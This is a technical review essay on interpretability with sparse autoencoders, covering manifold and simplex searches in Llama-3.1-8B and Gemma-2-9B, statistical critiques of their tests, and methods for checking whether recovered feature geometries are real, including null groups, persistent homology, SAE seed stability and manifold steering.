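Bhalla and colleagues then ran the pipeline on a BatchTopK SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features and an average budget of 64. It recovered three manifolds that they had already identified with labels: temperature, colour and political bias. They had measured political bias on a continuous scale, using a set of political statements expanded with GPT-5. Each manifold appeared as a separate community whose plot had a coherent shape. This is a success for a method that didn't use the labels, although the researchers knew what to look for.

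Bhalla and colleagues also report one manifold that nobody had described before. Its features respond to uncertainty in scientific writing, and its points seem to be arranged by the degree of measurement error or imprecision. They present this as a hypothesis generated by the pipeline. The main alternative is that the features form a topic community, a set that responds to the vocabulary of error bars and confidence intervals. Varying the stated uncertainty while keeping the rest of the sentence fixed could rule this out, if the activations moved along the curve in order. The paper's steering experiments used manifolds found with labels, so they don't show which explanation is right.

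### Four ways to draw a group

A group of features doesn't come with a picture, and different ways of drawing it can give different shapes. Bhalla and colleagues compared four on the days and colours manifolds, again using the top three features for each:

- Raw activations: apply PCA to the activations themselves. This doesn't use the SAE, so it serves as the reference.
- Projection: keep only the part of each activation that lies in the space spanned by the group's decoder directions, then apply PCA.
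- Partial reconstruction: apply PCA to the group's partial reconstructions.
- Strengths alone: use the strength of each feature as a coordinate.

The projection was the most faithful to the reference. In symbols, if the columns of $D_G$ are the group's decoder directions, the projection of an activation $x$ is

$$D_G\,(D_G^\top D_G)^{-1} D_G^\top x.$$

Unlike a partial reconstruction, the projection uses only the directions and ignores the encoder.

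For a shattered circle with eight features that fire one at a time, the partial reconstructions lie on eight short spokes and the strengths lie on eight separate axes, while the projection returns the full circle. With only three of the eight features, the partial reconstructions and strengths miss most of the circle, because none of the three fires there, but the projection still returns all of it. This probably explains much of the projection's advantage in a test that used only three features per manifold. A faithful projection is therefore weak evidence that the group encodes the manifold, because it shows only that the group's directions span roughly the right space.

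Goodfire's account of the pipeline also describes examining the geometry in the space that each cluster spans. Projecting activations onto that space lets in anything that overlaps with it, including other concepts. This risk is greater in ordinary text than in labelled prompts, where little besides the concept varies. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, an unrelated vector keeps about 3% of its length on average when projected onto the space of a group of three features, and about 16% for a group of 100. Partial reconstructions filter out more of this unrelated content because inactive features contribute nothing.

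### Firing patterns that can't occur

A classical theorem justifies interpreting couplings as direct dependence. If every firing pattern has nonzero probability and a model with only pairwise terms is correct, then $J_{ab} = 0$ exactly when features $a$ and $b$ are independent given all the others. The pairwise form is an assumption, since three features can depend on one another in ways that can't be seen by looking at any two of them.

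Exact TopK violates the condition about patterns because exactly $k$ features fire on every token, so any pattern with more or fewer is impossible. Suppose we know the states of all features except $a$ and $b$, and $k-1$ of those known features are firing. Then exactly one of $a$ and $b$ must fire, so they depend on each other even if they are otherwise unrelated.

The budget also makes the signs ambiguous. With exactly $k$ of $c$ features firing, the sum of $s_i s_j$ over all pairs is always

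$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2k-c)^2 - c\big].$$

Adding the same number to every coupling therefore doesn't change the relative probabilities of the permitted patterns. Only the penalty and the fitting procedure determine the sign of a weak coupling. The practical effect may be small, because if a fixed number of 512 features were active at random, any two would have a correlation of only about $-0.002$. Still, every SAE in the synthetic benchmark uses TopK.

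BatchTopK relaxes the constraint by letting the number of active features vary between tokens, and Bhalla and colleagues used it for the search in Llama. Some patterns of active features are still impossible, as they are in any SAE with more features than dimensions. In the small SAE from the beginning, which has four features and three dimensions, no activation makes features 1 and 4 fire while 2 and 3 stay inactive.

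Perfect shattering breaks the condition too. If two features never fire together, the best-fitting coupling is minus infinity, and the penalty determines the finite value that the method reports. So the theorem describes what a coupling would mean under ideal conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the pipeline works on an SAE. The fitted couplings can still usefully summarize which features help predict one another.

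### Dilution and redundant features

Bhalla and colleagues say that diluted features don't form well-defined communities, and they conclude that real SAEs are in the dilution regime. Taken literally, these claims imply that the pipeline should fail on the SAEs it was built for.

Redundant features are more likely to cause trouble than couplings of mixed sign. Step 3 uses absolute values, so a group with strong couplings of both signs can still form a good community. But suppose feature A depends on C with a coupling of 1, and the SAE has ten near-identical copies of C. The copies carry the same information, so the fit can divide the coupling among them in any way that adds up to 1. An even split gives each copy a coupling of 0.1, which may be too weak to distinguish from chance couplings. Conditioning on everything else then removes links within a manifold along with the indirect links it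 was meant to remove. Ordinary co-firing affinities avoid this problem because they are computed separately for each pair.

The groups for temperature, colour and political bias suggest that enough structure sometimes survives. Bhalla and colleagues say that recovery from diluted features requires the extra check on the spectrum and remains partial. They also say that features that respond to several things blur the firing statistics. No affinity can fix this, so the groups can only be as good as the way the SAE has divided the manifold.

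They describe the method as "a workaround, not a solution". Jerpelea and Ananthram mention in passing that they tried an Ising-style analysis on their own SAEs for vision models "without great success". Goodfire doesn't consider processing an SAE's directions after training the most efficient route, and has since moved to block-sparse featurizers. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) designed these in *Structuring Sparsity* to learn each concept's subspace during training.

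## Searching for simplexes: candidate belief states in Gemma-2-9B

The pipelines described so far accept any shape. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Matthew Levinson looked specifically for simplexes, because a theory of prediction implies that models should contain them. The search covered one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B and produced 13 candidate groups of features. Levinson then tested whether each group behaves like a set of probabilities that the model updates as it processes text.

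### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A simplex generalises the triangle. It has two corners, or vertices, if it is a line segment, three if it is a triangle and four if it is a tetrahedron. Every point in a simplex with vertices $v_1, \dots, v_K$ is a weighted average of them:

$$x = b_1 v_1 + \dots + b_K v_K, \qquad b_i \ge 0, \qquad b_1 + \dots + b_K = 1.$$

The weights are the point's barycentric coordinates. In a triangle, a vertex has coordinates such as (1, 0, 0), and the centre has (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A probability distribution over $K$ possibilities also consists of $K$ non-negative numbers that add up to one, so it corresponds to a point in the simplex, with each vertex representing certainty in one possibility.

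A model might need such a point if hidden states govern its training text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied a hidden Markov process with three states and three letters. At each step the state stays the same with probability 90%, or moves to either of the other two with probability 5% each. The new state then emits its own letter (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 85% and each of the other letters with probability 7.5%. A predictor sees only the letters, so the best it can do is to hold a belief $b$, a probability for each state, and update it after every letter $x$:

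$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and emits $x$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

| Letters seen so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
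| A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

The belief starts at the centre of the triangle and jumps about as letters arrive. It never reaches a vertex. Even after a long run of As, the probability of state 1 levels off at 98.9%, because the state may have just changed.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter and fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct beliefs. The beliefs that can occur form a fractal inside the triangle, and the mapped activations reproduced it. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

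In this example, a model that represented only its next prediction would contain the same triangle, because the probability that the next letter is A is $0.114 + 0.659\,b_1$ and the other letters follow the same rule. A second process avoids this ambiguity because several of its beliefs give identical predictions for the next token. There, distances between activations matched distances between beliefs well ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). But the pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers, so a search restricted to one layer, like Levinson's, could miss beliefs of this kind.

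### Whether to expect simplexes in a language model

As Shai and colleagues point out, a simplex over all the hidden states behind natural language would have more dimensions than an activation, so a language model could hold its beliefs only in compressed form. These beliefs might come in separate pieces. *The geometry of nonergodic composition* predicts that training data from many sources should produce one belief geometry per source, which grows or shrinks with how strongly the context supports that source. Each piece would then be multi-dimensional but absent most of the time, and a small group of SAE features could plausibly capture it.

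The direct evidence is still mostly from toy data. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to real language by steering Gemma-2-2B along one of eight unrelated SAE directions as it generated text. A hidden chain with eight states arranged in a ring chose the direction for each token, staying in the same state with probability 95% and otherwise moving to a neighbour. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained only on the resulting text tracked the ideal belief about the hidden state with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control transformer, trained on text whose chain could jump to any of the other seven states, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore probably comes from recognising the current state in recent tokens, and only a small part from having learned how the state moves.

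Beliefs needn't form a simplex either. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when a language model reads numbers drawn from a bell curve, its beliefs about the curve's mean and spread lie on smooth, curved surfaces. Simplex (2025), a research organisation that supported Levinson's work, has extended the theory to processes whose beliefs fill other convex shapes.

### From decoder directions to a fitted triangle

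Levinson used a public SAE with 16,384 features for layer 20, of which about 68 fire on an average token. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Sort the decoder directions into clusters that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and keep those with an estimated dimension of at least three.
2. Run web text through the model and compute each cluster's partial reconstruction at every token where at least one of its features fires.
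3. Fit simplexes with 2 to 7 vertices to these points.
4. Keep the clusters whose reconstruction error has an elbow, a number of vertices after which adding more helps much less.

The method in step 1 is k-subspace clustering. If $U_c$ is a matrix whose perpendicular unit columns span the subspace of cluster $c$, and $c(i)$ is the cluster of feature $i$, it tries to minimise

$$\sum_i \big\| d_i - U_{c(i)} U_{c(i)}^\top d_i \big\|^2,$$

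the total squared distance between the directions and their subspaces. It assigns each direction to the nearest subspace, refits each subspace by PCA, and repeats. This reaches only a local minimum, and *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces* (2017) warns that the result depends heavily on the starting point. Levinson started from directions that a matrix factorisation had picked out as widely spread, which worked much better than a random start. The method also usually needs the dimension of each subspace in advance, an assumption that *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering* (2022) calls impractical.

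Levinson ran the clustering twice, once with 512 clusters, averaging 32 features each, and once with 768, averaging 21. Any three directions fit in a three-dimensional subspace, so membership in a cluster is informative only when the cluster has more features than its subspace has dimensions. The method is therefore best suited to beliefs that the SAE has tiled or diluted.

Step 3 uses AAnet, which van Dijk, Tong and colleagues introduced in *Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2019). It builds on archetypal analysis, which describes each data point as a weighted average of a few extreme points, or archetypes. The classical method fits a simplex directly to the data, so it fits curved data poorly. For $K$ archetypes, AAnet's encoder network maps each data point to $K-1$ coordinates. The last coordinate is one minus their sum, and penalties push all $K$ to be non-negative. A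 decoder network then maps the coordinates back to the data. To test AAnet, van Dijk and colleagues projected a triangle onto progressively smaller spheres, which made it more curved. All six methods they compared found the corners when the triangle was nearly flat, but only AAnet still found them when it was strongly curved.

That flexibility makes a good fit less informative. A network that can flatten a bent triangle can also stretch a disc into a triangle, so an elbow at three vertices shows that the points need about two coordinates but is only weak evidence that they have three corners. Even a circle, such as the circle of weekdays, could produce an elbow at three, since a loop fits inside a triangle but not on a line segment.

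The screening left 13 clusters of 4 to 26 features each. Eleven had an elbow at three vertices and two at four. Three is the smallest number of vertices at which this search could find an elbow, because finding one requires the fitting errors for one fewer and one more vertex, and the fits began at two.

### The check with five known components

Before turning to Gemma, Levinson tested the pipeline on a transformer trained on data from five independent processes. Three were three-state processes like the one in the table, and two were "quantum" processes whose belief states fill a disc. Each token combined one output from every process, which gave 432 possible tokens. The task was deliberately hard, and the transformer predicted the right token only 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

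The pipeline found a separate cluster for each of the five components. Linear regressions from these clusters to the true beliefs had an average $R^2$ of 0.61 on held-out data. Individual scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, and the lowest and highest were both for three-state processes.

These results come from the best setting in a sweep over 13 SAE sparsities, with six clusters, close to the true number of components. Levinson knew the true beliefs and could tell which setting worked, but nothing in Gemma indicates whether 512 or 768 clusters is close to right. The regressions test whether a cluster contains the belief, not whether the belief has the fitted shape. The paper says the elbow identified the correct simplex for every component, but its appendix confirms this only for the three-state processes, and a disc has no correct number of vertices.

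### The tiling artifact and the test against it

When several features cover separate regions of some contextual variable, their partial reconstructions may fit inside a simplex even though the model never represents a mixture. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact, which is similar to shattering. The proposed test is whether the best single feature carries all the predictive information, as it should if the features only tile the variable, or whether prediction needs the full set of coordinates, as it does for a real mixture.

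The test uses texts near the vertices and the 50 possible next tokens whose log-probabilities vary most. For each token, Levinson fitted one linear model that predicts the log-probability from the barycentric coordinates, and one model per feature in the cluster that predicts it from that feature alone, then scored every model on held-out texts. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compared the 50 scores for the coordinates with the 50 scores for the best single feature. Levinson repeated the procedure with texts in the interior of the simplex, where the coordinates are more evenly mixed.

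Three of the 13 clusters passed near the vertices and four passed in the interior. Two passed in both regions, so five passed in at least one. The table gives the number of tokens for which the coordinates did better than the best feature and, where the paper reports it, the mean $R^2$ for each.

| Cluster | Features | Near the vertices | In the interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 50 of 50 (0.61 against 0.54) | 50 of 50 (0.24 against 0.16) |
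| 512_229 | 22 | 50 of 50 (0.38 against 0.24) | 29 of 50 |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 (0.44 against 0.31) |
| 768_596 | 6 | 49 of 50 (0.27 against 0.22) | 8 of 50 (0.00 against 0.09) |

Levinson concludes that the test directly rules out tiling for these clusters. I don't think it does, because the argument works for two regions but not for three. Suppose three features each fire in a different kind of context, and the contexts are equally common and never mix. Some token has a log-probability of $-1$ in the first context, $-2$ in the second and $-3$ in the third. The coordinates identify the context, so they explain all of the variance. A single feature can only separate one context from the other two, so it explains at most 75%, and pure tiling would pass the test.

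The problem is worst near the vertices, where the coordinates are by construction close to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). The interior results are better evidence, but they still compare a model with two free coordinates to a model with one. Comparing the triangle with the best pair of features would be fairer. However, the single-feature score is the best of up to 26 attempts per token, which favours the features somewhat, and eight clusters failed both tests despite the extra coordinate.

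The p-values make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Several are at the minimum the Wilcoxon test can return for 50 pairs, which is below $10^{-15}$. The test treats the 50 tokens as independent, but their log-probabilities come from the same texts and many presumably rise and fall together. If all 50 were copies of one token, the p-value would be just as small. The weakest pass, cluster 512_229 in the interior, has $p = 0.003$ and would not be significant after a standard (Bonferroni) correction for 26 tests.

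### What the features at the vertices respond to

For some clusters, Levinson lists the features active near each vertex, along with automatic descriptions from a public database, and these lists raise further doubts. In cluster 512_229, the same feature supplies practically all the activity at two of the three vertices, so the partial reconstructions there must point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in length. That looks more like one feature firing weakly and strongly than like two hidden states.

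Cluster 512_181 has the clearest predictive result, but only seven of its 26 features contribute noticeably at any vertex. Features for data structures and programming code dominate two vertices, and a feature for privilege and inequality in social contexts dominates the third. Levinson says this cluster may combine several distinctions in the text, which would improve prediction even if the cluster didn't represent a belief state. The difference between code and prose could be one of these distinctions.

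Levinson also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the vertices in 20 independent rounds. Most of the labels describe broad grammatical or stylistic differences, such as content words versus function words. Only one cluster received highly consistent labels, for instructional, promotional and metadata-like text, and it failed both predictive tests.

### Three null groups

For comparison, Levinson randomly divided the SAE's features into groups of the same sizes as the real clusters and applied the same screening. Only three of these null groups survived the screening, and none passed the predictive test. According to a caption in the paper, one null group passed in the interior, but this is probably a mistake because it contradicts the rows beneath the caption, the main text and the abstract.

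Levinson regards the contrast of five against zero as the central result. But if 5 of the 16 groups pass and being real makes no difference, all three null groups will be among the failures

$$\frac{11}{16} \times \frac{10}{15} \times \frac{9}{14} \approx 29\%$$

of the time. The null groups are also poorly matched to the real ones. They have 51, 47 and 17 features, and no real candidate has more than 26. A bigger group offers more chances for some single feature to do well, so the two largest null groups may have faced a harder test.

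The screening gives a stronger contrast between real and random groups. If there were equally many of each, as the description implies, a split of 13 to 3 or better would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. This assumes the groups are independent, which isn't quite true of clusters from two runs on the same features. Real clusters seem to have more low-dimensional structure than random groups. That isn't surprising, since step 1 selects features whose directions share a low-dimensional subspace, and their partial reconstructions have to lie in that subspace whatever the model uses them for.

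Another check compared the model's predictions for pairs of texts. In every real cluster, but also in every null group, predictions differed more between texts near different vertices than between texts near the same vertex. The difference was smaller in eight of the 13 real clusters than in any null group. Levinson treats the comparison only as a sanity check.

### Steering and the grammatical-person cluster

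If the model uses a simplex in its computation, pushing an activation towards a vertex should make the model write text typical of that vertex. Levinson used the AAnet decoder to find a direction towards each vertex and added it to the activations at three strengths, at one position, over the first several generated tokens, or throughout. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, judged whether the continuation matched the target vertex's label. Qwen could recognise the labels well enough for this test in eight of the real clusters.

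| Groups | Steering scores |
|---|---|
| Real clusters | 0.419, 0.356, 0.336, 0.289, 0.250, 0.242, 0.209, 0.118 |
| Null groups | 0.358, 0.272, 0.150 |

The average steering score is 0.28 for the real clusters and 0.26 for the null groups, and the best null group scores higher than seven of the eight real clusters. Each score also appears to be the best from nine combinations of steering strength and duration, which would inflate all of them. The steering results give no evidence that simplexes in general affect the model's behavior.

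Levinson puts more weight on the highest-scoring cluster, 768_596, because it is the only one that also passed the predictive test. Its three vertices seem to correspond to grammatical person: third-person description, first-person expression and second-person address. Steering between the third-person and first-person vertices had a success rate of 0.667 in one direction and 0.429 in the other.

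The second-person vertex is much weaker. Qwen recognised its label in only 6.9% of unsteered texts, yet 78% of the texts near a vertex were near this one. Levinson calls it a phantom vertex and suggests it represents a common default state. Without it, only a contrast between two kinds of text remains, which a single direction could represent.

This cluster also looks a lot like tiling. At each vertex, a different feature supplies at least 97% of the activity. The coordinates do better than the best feature near the vertices and worse in the interior, as one would expect from three separate categories. The features' automatic descriptions refer to programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases, not to grammatical person.

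The agreement between the two tests is less striking than it sounds, because only one of the five clusters that passed the predictive test qualified for steering. Even if steering scores were pure noise, that cluster would have had a one-in-eight chance of ranking first among the eight real clusters.

Levinson presents this as preliminary evidence and says that confirming it would require datasets with a known hidden state. Jerpelea's planted variable meets that requirement, giving a correct belief for every token of fairly natural text. Running the simplex search on an SAE for that transformer would show whether the predictive test distinguishes a tracked belief from features that tile.

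## Testing whether a recovered manifold is real

A ring or curve in a plot might arise by chance, be an artifact of one SAE, or accurately show a structure that the model never uses. The available tests, from weakest to strongest, are examining the shape itself, comparing it with what chance would produce, repeating the search on other SAEs, and intervening on the model.

### Why text alone produces circles

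Suppose a model has one vector for each day of the week, and the similarity (inner product) of two vectors depends only on how many days apart they are, counted the shorter way round. Let $c_0$ be the similarity of a day with itself, and let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be the similarities of days one, two and three apart. In the seven-by-seven table of similarities, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are always sines and cosines, whatever the four numbers are, and its eigenvalues are

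$$\lambda_m = c_0 + 2\sum_{r=1}^{3} c_r \cos\frac{2\pi m r}{7}, \qquad m = 0, 1, 2, 3.$$

PCA subtracts the average vector, which removes the constant component, $m = 0$. The other components come in pairs, a cosine and a sine that complete $m$ cycles per week. Plotting the pair with $m = 1$ puts the days at the corners of a regular heptagon, in calendar order. If similarity falls with distance, this pair always comes first, because

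$$\lambda_1 - \lambda_2 \approx 1.69\,(c_1 - c_2) + 3.05\,(c_2 - c_3),$$
$$\lambda_1 - \lambda_3 \approx 3.05\,(c_1 - c_2) + 1.36\,(c_2 - c_3),$$

and both differences are positive. Nothing in the derivation depends on what the model does with the days.

The plot also doesn't show how strong the pattern is. Similarities of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give the same regular heptagon as similarities of 1, 0.12, 0.1 and 0.1, but the first two components explain 72% of the variance in the first case and only 35% in the second. If all seven days were equally far apart, two components would still explain 33%.

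Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that real text comes close to meeting the condition. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur near each other depends mainly on the time between them. They studied word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector based only on such co-occurrence counts, and proved that the vectors inherit this symmetry. The months form a ring in these embeddings, even though the embeddings have no layers and do not answer questions about dates. The predicted curves also fit the activations of large language models well.

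Their theory predicts bends as well as circles. Co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two months. For many evenly spaced points on a ring of length 2, the pair of components that goes round $n$ times then has an amplitude proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the distance over which similarity decays. It follows that the first pair holds at most $6/\pi^2$, or 61%, of the variance, so a ring of this kind always has ripples outside its main plane. Years don't wrap round, and their first two components trace an open loop instead of a straight line. A bend in such a plot is therefore no sign that the concept has a second coordinate.

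Karkada and colleagues then deleted all the month–month co-occurrences from the Wikipedia statistics. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a ring in the right order (they left out "May", which has other meanings). Words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, while the numbers "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. So the ring of months is not an accident, but we would expect to find it in almost any system that summarises text well. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives a sphere that language models use for the positions of celestial objects.

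The proofs only cover word embeddings. A language model also adapts its activations to the context, and could build a shape that pairwise word counts don't explain. Comparing a recovered shape with the one in a plain word embedding helps to show whether those counts explain it.

### Order, distance and loops

Once the group has suggested a label, checking the order of the points is a better test of shape than looking at a plot. Ignoring rotation and direction, seven days can be arranged around a ring in 360 ways, and twelve months in about 20 million. The correct order is therefore fairly strong evidence against chance for days, and overwhelming evidence for months. It isn't evidence against the explanation from text statistics, which predicts the same order.

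In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) measured position along the curve for longer sequences. They took the GPT-2 features for years that Engels and colleagues had found, linked each point to its 10 nearest neighbours, and measured the distance from 1900 along the links. The resulting order had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the true order. They also showed that two components aren't enough, because the points in the Mistral clusters for days and months weave up and down through a third component that the original plots left out.

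Distances along the curve are a stricter test than order. Modell and colleagues first assumed that equal gaps in years would give equal distances, but this fitted badly. They then replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, since GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the correlation rose to 0.99. Under this formula, the step from 1998 to 1999 is 5.8 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901. A model may plausibly distinguish recent years more finely, but they chose this formula after the first one failed, so it needs a test on another model. For dates of the year, in an OpenAI text embedding model, the plain circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97.

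The method is fragile because a single false link can create a shortcut across the curve and distort many distances. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to prune the graph by hand, which lets them shape the result toward the curve they expect.

Persistent homology tests for loops without requiring a choice of plane or neighbour count. It starts with isolated points and gradually raises a distance threshold, linking any two points closer than the threshold and filling in a triangle when all three of its sides are present. A loop is "born" when links close around a hole and "dies" when filled triangles cover the hole. A loop that survives over a wide range of thresholds probably reflects the shape of the data.

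In persistent homology, seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 form a loop that is born at a distance threshold of 0.87, when neighbours connect, and dies at 1.95, when the most distant pairs connect. If the seven days instead had equally long, perpendicular vectors, all the links would appear at the same threshold and no loop would form. A little noise could still spread those vectors into a rough ring in a two-component plot. Unlike the plot, persistent homology uses every dimension, so a circle that extends into a third component still counts as a loop.

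It has several blind spots:

- It ignores labels, so it can't tell whether the days are in the right order.
- It can't distinguish seven separate states from a continuous ring, which was the point at issue between Engels and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues.
- A line has no hole, so it offers no positive evidence for temperature or age.
- If a concept's intensity varies down to zero, the circle fills in and the loop disappears. Rescaling every point to length one, as Modell and colleagues did, can bring it back.

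Noise in other dimensions also weakens the result. If each point of the heptagon has independent noise of length $s$, spread over many dimensions, a squared distance of $d^2$ becomes about $d^2 + 2s^2$. Without noise, the loop dies at 2.2 times the threshold at which it was born. This ratio falls to 1.5 when $s = 1$ and to 1.2 when $s = 2$. Partial reconstructions should contain less of this noise than whole activations. A ratio of 1.5 is impressive only if groups without a manifold would usually give lower ratios.

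### Comparing with chance

The random null groups in Levinson's simplex search matched the original clusters only in size. For a fair comparison, they should also match in firing rate, because features that fire often supply most of the points, and in direction similarity, because features with similar directions produce low-dimensional clouds whether or not they share a concept. One way to build such a group is to start from a random feature and keep adding features whose firing rates and cosines with the existing members resemble those in the real group.

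Matching on direction makes the test conservative, because some tight sets of features used as null groups will belong to real manifolds and raise the threshold for passing. An unusually tight group may also have few close matches. Researchers could then report results for looser matches as well, to show how much the answer depends on how closely the groups are matched.

Every choice made by looking at data, including the group, the principal components in the plot and the label, needs a check on other data. The data should be split by document, because tokens from the same document resemble one another. Testing on new text guards against patterns that were accidents of the first sample, but it doesn't correct for having inspected many groups. If someone looks through 800 groups and picks the roundest, that group will probably look round on new text too, since roundness is partly a fixed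 property of its features.

Correcting for the number of groups tested requires many null groups. If a test wrongly passes 5% of groups, looking through 500, as Engels and colleagues did in GPT-2, would produce about 25 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of groups, so with 1,000 groups, each needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less. With $N$ null groups, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(N+1)$, which a group gets when no null group scores as high, so passing requires at least 19,999 null groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the share of discoveries that are false instead. If ten of the 1,000 groups stand out equally, each needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less, and 1,999 null groups are enough.

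Another control replaces the network instead of the features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score well, although features that recurred across training runs largely disappeared. Grouping methods could use the same control. Nothing in a random network should arrange the vectors for different words in calendar order, so if a pipeline still produces an ordered ring of days, the ring must come from something other than the model's training.

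Passing these tests makes an accident unlikely. It leaves open whether the group is a product of one particular SAE.

### Repeating the search on other autoencoders

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features because they start from different random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this with 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. A feature counted as recurring in another run if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of some feature in the other run was at least 0.7. On average, features recurred in about 75% of the other runs.

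They also compared types of SAE. One of these, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single SAE to work at several sparsity budgets at once.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features recurring in at least 95% of runs | Features recurring in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
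| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

L1 features are the most stable but give the worst reconstruction. In the TopK SAEs, larger budgets made features less stable. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of features still almost never recurred after 10 billion tokens. These unstable features matter less to the model's predictions, and removing four times as many of them as stable features did less damage. They also fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

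However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space spanned by one run's unstable features also accounts well for the unstable features of other runs, so these features aren't just noise. In a synthetic test, they gave 20 of 100 true features directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Features for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, but the SAEs still recovered much of their shared low-dimensional structure. One would expect this if different SAEs divided the same manifold in different ways.

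The result for GPT-2 is much less specific. Together, the unstable features have an effective dimension of roughly 450–500, or 59–65% of the activation's 768 dimensions. A random subspace that large would contain around 60% of an average vector's squared length. Reproducing a 450-dimensional space doesn't show that any particular group of ten features will reappear.

The matching rule is also too lenient to detect a change in how an SAE tiles a circle. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46°. If one SAE tiles a centred circle with seven features and another uses the same tiles rotated by half the angle between neighbours, each feature is only about 26° from its nearest counterpart. All seven then count as recurring, even though every boundary has moved. Groups need to be compared as groups, for example by the angles between the subspaces they span or by how they arrange the same sentences.

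Bhalla and colleagues came closer to this by using optimal transport to compare SAEs without knowing which features correspond. Optimal transport finds the smallest total movement that turns one set of points into another. They compared decoder directions, feature strengths on random text, and feature strengths on points from known manifolds. Across SAEs, the directions matched weakly, the strengths on random text only slightly better, and the strengths on manifold points strongly. They conclude that SAEs share the geometry that their features jointly encode, but not the individual features.

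I think that conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is easier to pass than it looks. Prompts for one manifold vary in little besides one concept, so two SAEs have fewer ways to differ. An SAE that reconstructs activations well also has to preserve their geometry somehow, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. And because they chose the points using labels, the result doesn't show whether an unsupervised pipeline would find the same group in each SAE. Testing that would require rerunning the whole pipeline, including the grouping, on SAEs with different seeds and of different types.

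Even perfect recurrence doesn't prove that a manifold is real. All SAEs share some assumptions, and a strongly biased training method could produce the same misleading group every time. A ring that comes from the statistics of text should also recur everywhere, whether or not the model uses it.

### Steering along a curve or in a straight line

To find out whether a model uses a shape, someone has to change the activation and watch the output. Bhalla and colleagues did this for labelled manifolds in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B:

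1. Keep enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance on the manifold.
2. Divide the concept's range into 5 to 10 bins and average the activations in each.
3. Mark 5 to 10 evenly spaced points between each pair of neighbouring averages.
4. For each point, compute its difference from the manifold's overall mean, and add that difference to the activation of a prompt near the middle of the range.

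For temperature, they extended the prompt with ", which is" and tracked the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". The model's predictions changed smoothly along the path, so the manifold's principal components carry information that later layers use. But they didn't compare this path with a straight path between the same endpoints, so the experiment doesn't test whether the curve matters. The two paths would differ little if the manifold were nearly straight.

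Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* compares steering around a circle with steering in a straight line, using days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts were questions such as "What day comes five days after Sunday?" Steering around the circle from Monday to Friday moved probability from each day to the next. Steering in a straight line gave noisy outputs, including words that weren't days.

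A straight line from Monday to Friday should do badly here because it passes near the centre of the circle. The two days are 154° apart, measured through the weekend, so the midpoint of the line is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, and the activation there carries little information about the day. Its direction from the centre is between Saturday and Sunday, opposite Wednesday.

The accompanying paper, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, finds the same pattern in other reasoning tasks and in a video model. *The Shape of Beliefs* reports a similar contrast for beliefs about a bell curve, where straight-line steering often pushed activations off the curved surface and changed the mean and the spread together.

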